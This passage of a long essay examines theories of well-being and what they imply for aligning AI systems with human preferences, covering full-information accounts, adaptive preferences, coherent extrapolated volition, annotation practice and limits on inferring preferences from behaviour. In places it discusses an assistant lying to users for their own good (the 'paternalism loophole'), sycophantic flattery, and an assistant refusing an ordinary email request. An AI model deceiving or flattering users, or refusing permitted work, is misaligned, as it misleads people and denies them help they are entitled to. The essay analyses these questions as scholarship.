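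The writer Gwern notes in *Against utilitarianism* that this argument tacitly assumes the adviser must never make a mistake. Without that assumption, much of the difficulty goes away. Stephen Campbell argues, in a thesis Gwern cites, that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, as our rankings of ice cream flavours are. That seems right when one life is much better than the other. It helps less with opera and ballads, where the bias left by experience may be larger than the difference the adviser is trying to judge.

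Sobel's fourth objection is that an adviser who has known perfection might see the actual person as we would see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead. Railton asks the adviser to imagine being in her position, which should make that conclusion less likely. But he admits in a footnote that the adviser may be unable to set aside his own desires, and that giving people full information may change the preferences we wanted to measure.

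Loeb's objections are more practical. As Gwern reports them, a person would need several lifetimes to learn enough, and new information could keep changing the verdict. Brandt had made the task easier by limiting the facts to the science of the person's own day, but Loeb replied that a person's good would then depend implausibly on the date. A desire to smoke could have passed Brandt's test in 1900 and failed it in 1970, although cigarettes did the same damage in both years. Gwern answers that a sufficiently powerful mind would not share our limits of memory and time. Perhaps it would not, but it would be less like the person it is supposed to advise. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limits we idealise away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

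### Why the actual person should listen

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from the attractive idea of a bird's-eye view of all the lives we might lead. Rosati thinks that a person's good must connect with something she cares about, and one of her objections is that, even if such a view is possible, what a person would want for herself from it may not. Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, illustrates this objection with a woman who hates chocolate. She has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to. A more serious example is a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her fully informed self must be able to feel the hurt she causes in order to understand it, and will probably want her to stop. But if she has no empathy, that wish may not matter to her.

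The pie is a poor example against Railton. His adviser knows that the woman hates chocolate and would take this into account, as the informed Lonnie did with Lonnie's distaste for clear liquids. The unempathetic friend is a harder case for him, because the adviser's wish depends on a capacity the friend lacks, though philosophers dispute whether that matters. Sarch (2010) rejected all five of Rosati's arguments that nothing can be good in itself for a person unless she can care about it. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replied to a related argument by counting people's ideals among their motives. If the friend would like to be kinder than she is, the adviser's wish already appeals to one of her motives.

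Rosati also doubts that the adviser could exist, because anyone changeable enough to appreciate both a life of close attention to others and a life of stubborn obtuseness would have no stable character left to prefer either. Norlin thinks she shows only that such a being is hard to imagine. He adds that we could require the adviser to know only what the person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know, and that Rosati might accept this.

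Both of her objections apply with special force to taste. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who is miserable abroad and about to turn on some boring radio news, unaware of a music festival near his flat. Would his informed self want him to go? Zhuang sees three possibilities, each of them bad for Railton:

- We can't know. Then the account seems to rest on an unexplained fact about what David thinks is good for him, which is circular.
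- We know because David already loves music. Then what is good for him depends on his present state of mind, and someone who has never heard music gets no answer.
- We know because David would love music if he were fully informed. But the actual David may feel nothing when he hears it, so it is unclear what he gains by going.

The first is the weakest, since there can be a fact about what David would want even if no one else can find it out. The third is close to Rosati's objection, and Railton has a partial answer. He includes Lonnie's ability to acquire new tastes among the facts that fix Lonnie's interests. If David would begin to enjoy music after a few evenings, the festival could be good for him now as a first step. If he would never enjoy it, the informed David has no reason to send him.

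*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) argues that my fully informed self can reasonably want me to want something only if I could acquire that desire rationally, and that this limits its wishes to what it could reliably convey to me. A love of late Beethoven is hard to convey in words to someone who has never heard a quartet, so the informed self could at most recommend lessons.

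### Settling for ordinary information

If the trouble comes from appealing to an ideal adviser, we could use a less demanding standard. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes the preferences people actually have, the informed preferences they are able to form with accurate information and careful judgement, and the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers. He concedes that the criticisms cast doubt on theories based on actual or ideal preferences, but he defends theories based on informed preferences, which can be partly inconsistent and rest on incomplete information.

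The economist Robert Sugden and his colleagues object that economists who correct people's choices for error imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person, though psychology offers no evidence that such an agent exists. Fumagalli replies that we can check whether a preference rests on accurate information and is consistent with the person's other preferences without supposing that such an agent produced it. He points to a method by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in which one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice varies with features of the situation that shouldn't matter, the method doesn't rank the options, unless some of her choices rest on a demonstrable misunderstanding of them.

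That rule is sensible for toothpaste, but it leaves open the case of the woman who means to watch a documentary and scrolls through her phone until midnight. She understands both options perfectly well, and she would probably choose the documentary if someone asked her at lunchtime. The result also depends on which preferences people are "able" to form. Oliver's informed preference may be quite unlike his present one if it includes what he could come to prefer after 100 evenings of Mozart, but his taste is probably already informed if only what he could conclude this afternoon from a good description counts.

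### Preferences shaped by a lack of options

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable as his model for adaptive preferences, which people form because they lack options. These preferences make life more bearable, but they also make satisfaction a poor guide to how well someone is doing, because a person who has given up on having more can be satisfied with very little.

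In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women she met in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme came to their village, they had apparently not thought of their situation as unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Information can explain much of that change, but a lack of information does less to explain the attitude of Jayamma, who had carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for most of her life. The men there earned more and could learn better-paid work, while the women could not. Jayamma knew this and saw no point in getting upset about it.

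If she had learned that acceptance as a girl, it might survive any number of vivid repetitions of the facts and so count as rational by Brandt's test. Fumagalli mentions adaptation as a reason not to trust actual preferences, but Jayamma's preference could rest on accurate beliefs about her options and be consistent with her other preferences. Railton's adviser does better because he knows what her life would have been like with training and equal pay. The fox is still a problem for Railton, though. A fully informed fox knows that the grapes are sweet and that he will never reach them. He might well want his ordinary self to stop wanting them, since the wanting only hurts. Read literally, Railton's formula would then imply that the grapes are not good for the fox, but it follows only that he is better off not longing for them.

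Elster looked instead at how the preference arose. An adaptive preference forms without the person noticing and should reverse if the options change back, whereas a preference learned from experience of both options should last. We can test this, but a preference can have the wrong kind of history and still be for something good. A runner who loses the use of her legs may take up chess only because she can no longer run, and come to love it. Few of us would want to correct her. She seems to differs from Jayamma in that chess is worth loving while unequal pay is not worth accepting, which is a judgement about chess and pay. Nussbaum made such judgements openly. She listed things that every person should be able to have or do, including bodily health and play, and did not make the list depend on whether people had learned to live without them.

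### Extrapolating the wishes of humanity

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the first standard to humanity as a whole. He proposed that a very powerful AI system should aim for what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. He called this our coherent extrapolated volition. The system would act on it only where people's extrapolated wishes converge.

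In a comment on the LessWrong essay, Yudkowsky explained how this might work for a single person. The system builds a model that predicts the person's decisions. If the person believes that a glass of bleach is water, an accurate model predicts that they will drink it. The system then replaces the person's beliefs in the model with its own more accurate ones, keeps the person's values, and runs the model again. The model now predicts that the person would choose water. Yudkowsky admitted that real human decisions are too messy for a procedure this simple, and that separating out what people value would be most of the work.

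crazy88 and their co-author think the proposal escapes some of Sobel's objections, because Yudkowsky was not trying to define what is good for people. He wanted a way of finding it out that is accurate enough for a machine to use. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade with one another like a parliament. This gives the many voices a way to reach a decision, and no version has to live every life and forget it. The fourth objection keeps much of its force, since the members may still look down on the original person. And if most of the paths lead to madness, a parliament chosen at random will be mostly mad.

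The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once held a view like this about his own values and came to doubt it for three reasons. The first is circularity. There are many ways to idealise a person, and we need some way to choose among them. If we choose by her present wishes, those may be confused or mistaken. If we choose by her idealised wishes, we first need to know which idealisation produced them. We also can't accept a process just because the person it produces approves of it, since a cult recruit who becomes a believer also approves of how she got there.

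Carlsmith's second reason is indeterminacy. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. A fully informed altruist would have read it, and it is unclear whether reading it would have taught her something about her values or made her lose them. Carlsmith also suspects that the order in which people read and experience things often matters. Railton had hoped to reach A+ through a long series of small corrections like Lonnie's, assuming their order made no difference, but he called that a big "if".

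Another problem is passivity, because someone who treats her values as the output of a procedure keeps waiting for an answer that only she can give. Even with full information, she could ask what she would choose with full information and still have no answer. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and he treats his imagined better selves as advisers he is free to overrule. A machine that acted on one extrapolation of humanity's values would make many of those choices for us.

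He still thinks idealisation has some use. Hardly any plausible idealised version of him would spend its life eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him, however vague the procedure is. The first standard therefore works best where nearly every reasonable way of informing a person leads to the same preference. That is true of Lonnie's milk and the glass of bleach, but probably not of Oliver's choice between Radiohead and Mozart.

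### Things that are better whatever anyone prefers

David Enoch thinks that people who idealise preferences are relying on the second standard without admitting it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, reports Enoch's comparison with a watch. We put a fresh battery in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a run-down watch would be as good as any other. Enoch argues that improving people's information likewise makes sense only if there is an independent truth about what is good, which their improved desires would track better.

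Sobel, who had called full-information theories unworkable fifteen years earlier, defended the reason for idealising. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, we would clean her palate between tastings, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These steps help her respond to what the ice cream is really like, without assuming that one flavour ought to win. The same reasoning applies to someone who has never tasted pineapple and would love it. This is a good answer to Enoch, but it also shows the limit of the first standard, which treats her favourite as the right answer for her once the tasting is fair. A music teacher usually wants to say more than that about a pupil who knows both songs well and loves the lesser one.

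The teacher can say it on the second standard. Fumagalli describes objective list theories, on which certain goods, such as health, education and friendship, make people better off whether or not they want or enjoy them. If some songs are better than others in a similar way, education has a fact to aim at, and a pupil can be wrong about it even after giving the songs a fair hearing. The grass counter can be wrong too, however much he knows, and Jayamma's contentment does not make her wages fair. AI developers would also have something to aim at besides users' approval.

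We then need to explain how anyone knows these facts. Lists of goods differ. The legal philosopher John Finnis included religion in his, while Nussbaum's includes relations with animals. Loeb's *Gastronomic Realism* illustrates the problem with food. Loeb's dislike of green peppers is an ordinary psychological fact, and how most people respond to a food is an ordinary social one, but neither establishes that one food is simply better than another. We could ask people whose judgement we have reason to trust, such as Hume's true judges, but we would need to know that they detect quality and don't just share a taste. Railton's feedback helps with health, because people who drink the wrong thing feel ill, but neglecting Haydn's music produces no such symptoms.

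Agreement among experienced people would not strongly favor either standard, because both predict it. On the second standard, people should agree because they perceive the same fact, but Railton also expects people to agree about what is good for them wherever they are alike. Lasting disagreement among well-informed judges would be a bigger problem for the second standard, because its defenders would have to say who is mistaken and how they can tell.

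The other difficulty is that a true standard might have little to do with the person it judges. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind desire-based theories, which is that we must not judge how well a person's life has gone by goals completely alien to their own. Even if Mozart is better than Radiohead, it is hard to see what Oliver would gain from a lifetime of listening to Mozart if he could never enjoy it. Teaching can sometimes bring people to like what is better. But if Oliver learned to enjoy Mozart, that would not by itself prove that Mozart was better, because he might have come to enjoy almost anything after enough exposure.

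## The arguments that AI should not aim at preferences

Developers who train AI systems on people's preferences have the same problem with every user, who may prefer something only because they are used to it. One response is to improve the preferences before training on them, but several recent critics argue that preferences are the wrong target altogether.

Arguments that AI should not aim at preferences go against common practice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that 82% used preferences to stand in for values. It also found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 90% treated values as measurable, and 91% named no particular group whose values the AI should follow.

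The sample may exaggerate the pattern. The reviewers looked at papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four well-known works, including the study by Ouyang and colleagues, so they were likely to find research that uses preferences. They also found it hard to judge whether a paper defines values. Pairs of reviewers agreed on this about 75% of the time, but scored only 0.22 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed more often on whether a paper relies on preferences, at 86%, with a score of 0.47.

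### Four theses and what is wrong with them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide preferentism into four theses:

1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, and a number for each outcome, its utility, can represent how strongly they prefer it.
2. A rational agent, human or machine, maximises expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.
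3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

They object to the first thesis because people make systematic errors and because some preferences do not fit on a single scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy while facing a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A woman facing this choice may prefer neither option without thinking them equally good. If they were exactly equal, adding $100 to the offer of moving would settle the matter, but she will probably be as torn as before. No pair of utilities describes her preferences, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

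Their deeper claim is that people construct preferences out of reasons and values. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. The tired woman choosing between a documentary and a comedy first evaluates each film in several ways, such as how informative and how restful it is. She then weighs these evaluations against one another, if she can, and finally decides. A ranking records only that she judged the documentary the better way to spend the evening. Another viewer might rank the films the same way because a friend will ask about the documentary tomorrow, but the two viewers would want different things next week.

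This makes it easier to say where a preference has gone wrong. The woman may have misjudged a documentary that is full of errors, or she may give too much weight to being informed when she badly needs a rest. A reward model can still learn many of people's reasons from thousands of comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not want to stop collecting these comparisons, but they object to treating the ranking as all that people care about.

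The usual argument for the second thesis is that traders can exploit anyone who does not maximise expected utility, as they could exploit the stamp collector with the circular preferences. The woman who is torn about moving seems exploitable too. Since she prefers neither option, she might trade the move with $100 for staying, and then trade staying for the move without the $100. But she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, a rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. They also point out that expected utility theory covers how people should satisfy their preferences, but not which preferences they should have, so even the man who counts blades of grass could maximise expected utility flawlessly.

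The third thesis faces a problem when preferences change. If a person changes her mind because she has learned new facts, an AI system could try to serve the informed preference. But people also practise an art form to appreciate it better, and it is unclear whether an assistant should serve the taste they have or the one they are working towards. A system that maximises satisfaction might steer them towards whichever taste is easiest to satisfy.

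The fourth thesis has a theorem behind it. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a planner who maximises expected utility on behalf of *n* people who do the same. If the planner prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, then the planner's utility for an outcome *x* must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem assumes that people have utilities, which the torn woman lacks, and it does not determine the weights. Harsanyi gave a separate argument for making them equal. Even with equal weights, the sum depends on which questions the developers ask. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a language model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Adding up the answers measures how much people would enjoy the stories, but not whether copying them is fair to the writers.

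### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow norms that suit their roles and that the people affected have negotiated. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should act as a good assistant would, without claiming to be certain what a person wants or to know the best answer to a hard choice. A good assistant also lets people's values grow without manipulating them, and might refuse to help an angry user hurt someone. Such an assistant could find a recording for Callard's music student and point out where the theme returns, then let her decide whether to keep listening.

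They think that developers already work somewhat like this, whatever they call it. The annotators in the study by Ouyang and colleagues judged which answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, rather than which they would enjoy. Similarly, a dog show judge decides which poodle best fits the breed standard, even if the judge would rather own a different kind of dog. Preferences of this kind are evidence about the standard that developers are aiming for.

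This partly answers the question of the annotator who recognises flattery and wants it. If the instructions ask for the more helpful response and flattery is not helpful, an annotator who chooses the flattering response is wrong, even if they like being flattered. But somebody still has to decide that good assistants do not flatter.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several fallbacks in case negotiation fails. Developers could use norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Where an AI system hardly affects anyone else, each group could have its own. The researchers hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety standards for systems that can seriously harm outsiders. Taste mostly falls under the second case. Oliver's playlist, for example, harms nobody, so negotiated norms would probably not restrict it.

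Negotiation may be more worrying when it succeeds, because people can agree to an unfair arrangement. The workers at Jayamma's brick kiln, for example, might all have agreed that women should carry bricks and men should learn the better-paid jobs.

### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject preferentism but also object to the negotiated approach. They think that people's values are often part of the problem, and that negotiation among people with harmful values may endorse those values. They propose minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that nobody can negotiate away.

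Competence is the objective, and the other three limit how a system may pursue it. A competent business plan produces a viable business, whether or not the customer liked reading it. An honest system does not say anything that is false or misleading by its own probability estimates. Lawfulness mainly means not helping people pay bribes, fabricate evidence or otherwise get around rules that should apply to everyone. It does not require a system to carry out every lawful request. A system may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer testimonial. If no answer stays within the limits, it should refuse.

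Kazeev and Phan support their low opinion of majority preferences with surveys, some more convincing than others. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable, which suggests that local preferences could conflict with the floor. They also report that 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but many of those people may have been complaining about this rather than approving of it. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that bringing up a child properly requires physical punishment. This is a majority view in some countries but not globally, so whether an AI system trained on preferences would endorse it depends on whose preferences the developers combine.

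#### Lies that help

A system that aims at good outcomes also has an incentive to deceive. Kazeev and Phan note that exaggerated confidence in a treatment can help patients stick to it, and overstatement can help someone get through marathon training. They call this the "paternalism loophole" and consider it the mirror image of sycophancy, in which the system aims for approval.

Suppose 60 out of 100 patients complete a treatment when an assistant describes its chances of success honestly, and 75 do when it exaggerates them. If the designers score the assistant by completions and subtract 10 points for lying, the lie still scores higher, 65 to 60. If they subtract 20, honesty scores higher, 60 to 55, but only until the system finds a lie that persuades 85 patients. Kazeev and Phan therefore make honesty a constraint, so the system never weighs the benefits of a lie.

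They let the assistant choose what to emphasise and when to bring it up, as an honest doctor can. The line between emphasis and dishonesty is hard to draw, because their definition of honesty also forbids strategic omissions, and emphasising one fact usually means passing over another. They also concede that an assistant that lectured everyone who wanted a sales pitch would soon lose its users. They would therefore hold AI to a higher standard of integrity than the surrounding society and raise that standard over time, which gives users' preferences some influence over how strictly the floor applies.

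#### Whether the floor is Western

Kazeev and Phan expect critics to call the floor a set of Western Enlightenment values, and they grant that their defence of it comes from a tradition. Their main reply is that each part can be checked against something other than popular opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the system itself believes, and lawfulness against how predictably and evenly the rules apply. They say attitudes to gender roles have no such check.

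That shows we can check the floor, but not that it should come first, since we could also check whether an AI system's advice conforms to a religious text. Their better argument is that the floor helps people achieve almost any goal, which they call "an objectivity of means, not of ends". For example, a devout farmer and an atheist banker both need accurate weather forecasts. The argument works well for accuracy and competence, but less well for lawfulness, since the banker's plan may depend on a bribe.

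Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that honesty and lawfulness are less secure on this basis. They would forbid a kind lie even if the idealised humanity in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition approved of it. Here they rely on a moral commitment, which may well be a good one, but a culture that values kindness over candour could reasonably dispute it.

#### What the floor leaves open

Suppose a pupil who loves a pop song asks an assistant whether a Haydn quartet is better. An accurate assistant won't make things up about either piece, and an honest one won't feign enthusiasm. What counts as competent help depends on what the pupil wants. If she wants to relax, the song may be the right recommendation. If she wants to learn to love quartets, a good listening plan leaves her loving them a year later. Accuracy, honesty and competence don't determine which of these she should want.

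Kazeev and Phan accept this limit. They say the user's goal determines how to measure success, and that advice about education, for example, might aim at earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. They want AI to present a range of reasonable views when people disagree about such goals without violating the floor. They also leave conventions such as date formats to the user, with the exception of imperial units.

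Under this floor, an AI can therefore correct the man who thinks that fluoride does nothing for his teeth. But it would help the grass counter count grass, and it could only tell Jayamma what she already knew about the men's wages.

### Values richer than a ranking

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want AI systems to represent people's ends without choosing those ends for them. They object that a preference ranking mixes values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Economists try to remove these distortions, for instance by ignoring choices made under the influence of addiction, but deciding what counts as a distortion requires a view about what matters, which the ranking does not contain.

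Written principles have a different weakness, which is that they can be ambiguous. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI system told to "be helpful" could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers, and each response is helpful in some sense.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which specify what kind of thing a value is and how values relate to one another. Their most developed example comes from earlier work by Oliver Klingefjord and others, who asked Americans how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. A poll would have produced two camps. The researchers instead took these steps:

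1. A language model interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in choosing a good response. Some participants began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and went on to mention chances for the girl to consult trusted mentors.
2. The researchers kept the considerations that people valued for their own sake, and left out slogans and mere means to other ends.
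3. Participants judged whether a person who came to follow one value instead of another in this situation would have become wiser.
4. The researchers combined these judgements into a network, called a moral graph, and used it to identify the values that participants considered wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is unusually high agreement for anything involving abortion. But people can consider a procedure fair even when its result is unwise, as they often do with elections. The interviewer may also have influenced the answers. A believer might say that scripture was the point of her first answer, and that the conversation replaced it with something blander.

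Edelman and colleagues say that economists who clean up preferences need a view about what counts as a value. Their own approach needs one too, because it leaves out slogans. They accept this and think it better to state such a view openly. They compare it to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they can say. They also describe their approach as still mostly theoretical.

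The third step is the most relevant to correction because it requires people to distinguish an improvement from a mere change. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a new value is better if it repairs an error or omission in the old one, or explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as ways of respecting the other person. This test is more promising than asking people whether they are happy with how they have changed, but a group of cult recruits would still pass it.

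### What it means to correct an annotator

Developers usually need people to judge examples, whatever the AI is meant to aim at. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) gives three possible reasons why those judgements should count. We can apply these to the earlier case, in which 70 of 100 annotators prefer answer A and 30 prefer B.

On the extension model, annotators stand in for designers who have no time to judge every answer. Coyne says the study by Ouyang and colleagues fits this model, because the researchers said they were aligning the language model to their own preferences and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. On this view, if the designers would have chosen B, the 70 are wrong and the designers may overrule them.

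On the evidence model, annotators tell designers something the designers do not already know, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct. If 101 annotators judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a wrong answer sounds confident enough to lower each annotator's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. Here too correction makes sense, and designers can supply the facts or hire pharmacists. But they should not overrule annotators merely because they disagree with them, since the annotators may know better.

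Coyne also counts annotators' judgments as evidence when they show what a community finds offensive. A 70–30 split among the annotators is then itself the finding. An annotator who guesses what other people think can be wrong, and a poll could correct her. But if she belongs to a representative sample and says that a joke offends her, persuading her otherwise makes the sample less representative.

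On the authority model, annotators represent the public like a small legislature. Their decision gives the designers a reason to act because of who made it, whether or not it matches an independent truth. Coyne recommends this model for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Designers who dismissed the 30 dissenters, or trained them to give the approved answer, would destroy the independence that gave the vote its authority.

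Some correction is still possible. A panel member who misread an answer can reread it, and the designers can give everyone accurate information, much as a court informs a jury. After that, the designers have no independent standard for judging the decision wrong, though they can hold a new vote or argue that the panel exceeded its powers.

Coyne thinks designers often leave annotators unsure which of these jobs they are doing. Annotators told to choose the "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answer might not know whether to apply company policy, their own view or the community's. Coyne proposes that different people judge different qualities under different rules. Designers could choose a chatbot's tone themselves, because no tone is objectively correct and the chatbot is their product.

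It is less clear who should judge poems. Coyne advises looking at the standard behind the question. If some poems are better whatever anyone prefers, annotators' judgments are evidence about which ones, and designers should look for people like Hume's true judges. If no poem is better in that sense, poets may have no more standing than anyone else, and a designer who corrects an annotator's love of rhyme only replaces one taste with another.

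### The case for keeping preferences

All of these alternatives let some people decide what is good for others. A developer who aims at preferences may satisfy foolish ones, but at least has to find out what people want. AI systems that correct unusual preferences too readily may also remove the evidence that experts are wrong. In Hume's day, an assistant built on the best critical opinion would have steered readers away from *The Pilgrim's Progress*, and critics might never have had to change their minds about it.

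*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper about designing AI to support human flourishing, leaves open when a system may put a user's longer-term good ahead of what they say they want. It also leaves open whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define that good.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that the norms built into an AI system could in principle be coercive. One of their examples is an assistant that refuses a request about gendered language in an email because of how its makers aligned it. Other people's values constrain the writer, and the responsibility lies with whoever set the rules. They add that whether this is coercion depends on background conditions. Presumably it matters a great deal whether the writer can easily switch to another assistant or write the email without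 one.

They also note that people usually accept a teacher's authority over pupils, within limits. This comparison is awkward for anyone who hopes AI will educate taste, because parents and the law give teachers that authority and can take it away, while a company that sells a chatbot to adults has no such authority.

People may welcome an adviser who disagrees with them without wanting it to take over. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants preferred an AI adviser that reasoned from their own values, even when it did not recommend the option those values favoured. When the researchers asked about tasks that would give the AI more autonomy, this preference weakened and more participants chose to use no adviser.

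The critics answer part of this case well by pointing out that someone still has to choose when an AI aims at preferences. A developer has to decide whether to count clicks, ratings or considered judgements, whose to count, and how to combine them. The woman who meant to watch a documentary gets one kind of phone if the developer counts her scrolling and another if the developer asks her the next day. Kazeev and Phan add that, in practice, "aggregate preference" means the preferences of whichever people the annotation budget happened to cover.

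That reply does not remove the worry about paternalism, but addressing the worry does not require making preferences the target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include respect for a person's autonomy among the norms for a good assistant, so the user can keep the final say over her evening even if her preference is mistaken. The objection applies strongly to an assistant that hides the pop song, but much less to one that suggests the quartet and accepts a refusal. Still, an assistant that made the same suggestion to millions of people could gradually change what a whole society likes, even though each person was free to refuse.

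## Formal models of mistaken and changing preferences

An assistant that leaves the final say to its user still needs some idea of what she wants, and it often has to infer this from what she does. Computer scientists call this task inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that does well under a given reward function, which scores each action in each situation. The inverse task is to infer the reward function from observed behaviour. If people sometimes act against their own preferences, an assistant meant to correct them must also distinguish what they want from their mistakes in pursuing it.

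### What behaviour cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's preferences from their errors in pursuing them. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. A pair (p, R) fits the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the observed policy.

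Suppose a woman always picks A over B. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of A | Value of B | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the option she values more |
| Anti-rational | 0 | 1 | Picks the option she values less |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Picks A whatever the values are |

All three predict the same choice every time, so watching her pick A a thousand more times would not tell us which is right. The theorem extends this to every case by showing that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

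The ambiguity remains even if the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Watching her in more situations therefore doesn't resolve it, though it would help if we knew she was rational, because her choices among new options would reveal more of her ranking. Asking her doesn't resolve it either, since answering a question is also behaviour.

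The ambiguity could harm her if an assistant has to choose for her. Each option's value can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If the assistant picks A, the true values might be −1 for A and 1 for B, and she loses 2. If it picks B, the values might be the other way round. It can limit her expected loss to 1, half the worst possible loss, by tossing a coin. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, no strategy can guarantee an expected loss of less than half the worst possible.

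### Why simpler explanations do not help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, and the anti-rational woman looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any planner and reward function that fit her behavior can be used to generate her policy, so the program that produces them cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.

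The odd explanations are hardly any longer than that. The habit explanation is the policy plus an instruction to ignore all values. The rational explanation gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and adds an instruction to pick the highest number. The anti-rational explanation gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and adds an instruction to pick the lowest number.

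Suppose the policy takes 10,000 bits to write down. Each odd explanation might then take 10,100, while a sensible account, on which she likes vegetables, gives in to doughnuts and is bad at planning, might take 12,000. Reversing both what she wants and how she pursues it gives a mirror image of the sensible account that takes only a few more bits, for two minus signs. Favouring shorter programs would therefore rank the odd explanations above the sensible one, and would barely distinguish the sensible one from its mirror image.

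The results about the odd explanations and the mirror image hold in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is longer. They point out that it would have to contain a great many numbers. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include the size of each such effect. People's judgements of what is irrational also differ between cultures, and one person's can change with the order of the questions, so the account would partly reflect the judgements of whoever wrote it. Even if Armstrong and Mindermann are wrong about the length, the mirror image shows that simplicity cannot determine what someone wants.

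Yet people routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and hold that observation alone cannot supply them.

One of their examples is a poker player with a full house, who will lose only if her opponent holds two particular tens. He has been betting very confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and is relying on the odds. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but either would lead her to call. If we could inspect the procedure in her head, we might see whether it uses the cards or his manner, but only if we already knew what each step stood for.

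Nobody would build an assistant that took the anti-rational explanation seriously, but the assumptions that rule it out also affect judgments about cases that reasonable people dispute, such as whether an evening of scrolling is a lapse or a choice.

### Assuming a particular bias

Researchers usually assume that people choose what they prefer apart from random errors, as in the logistic model that reward models use. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, instead modeled particular errors. People in their model can hold false beliefs and give too much weight to nearby rewards. A reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a larger k means more impatience.

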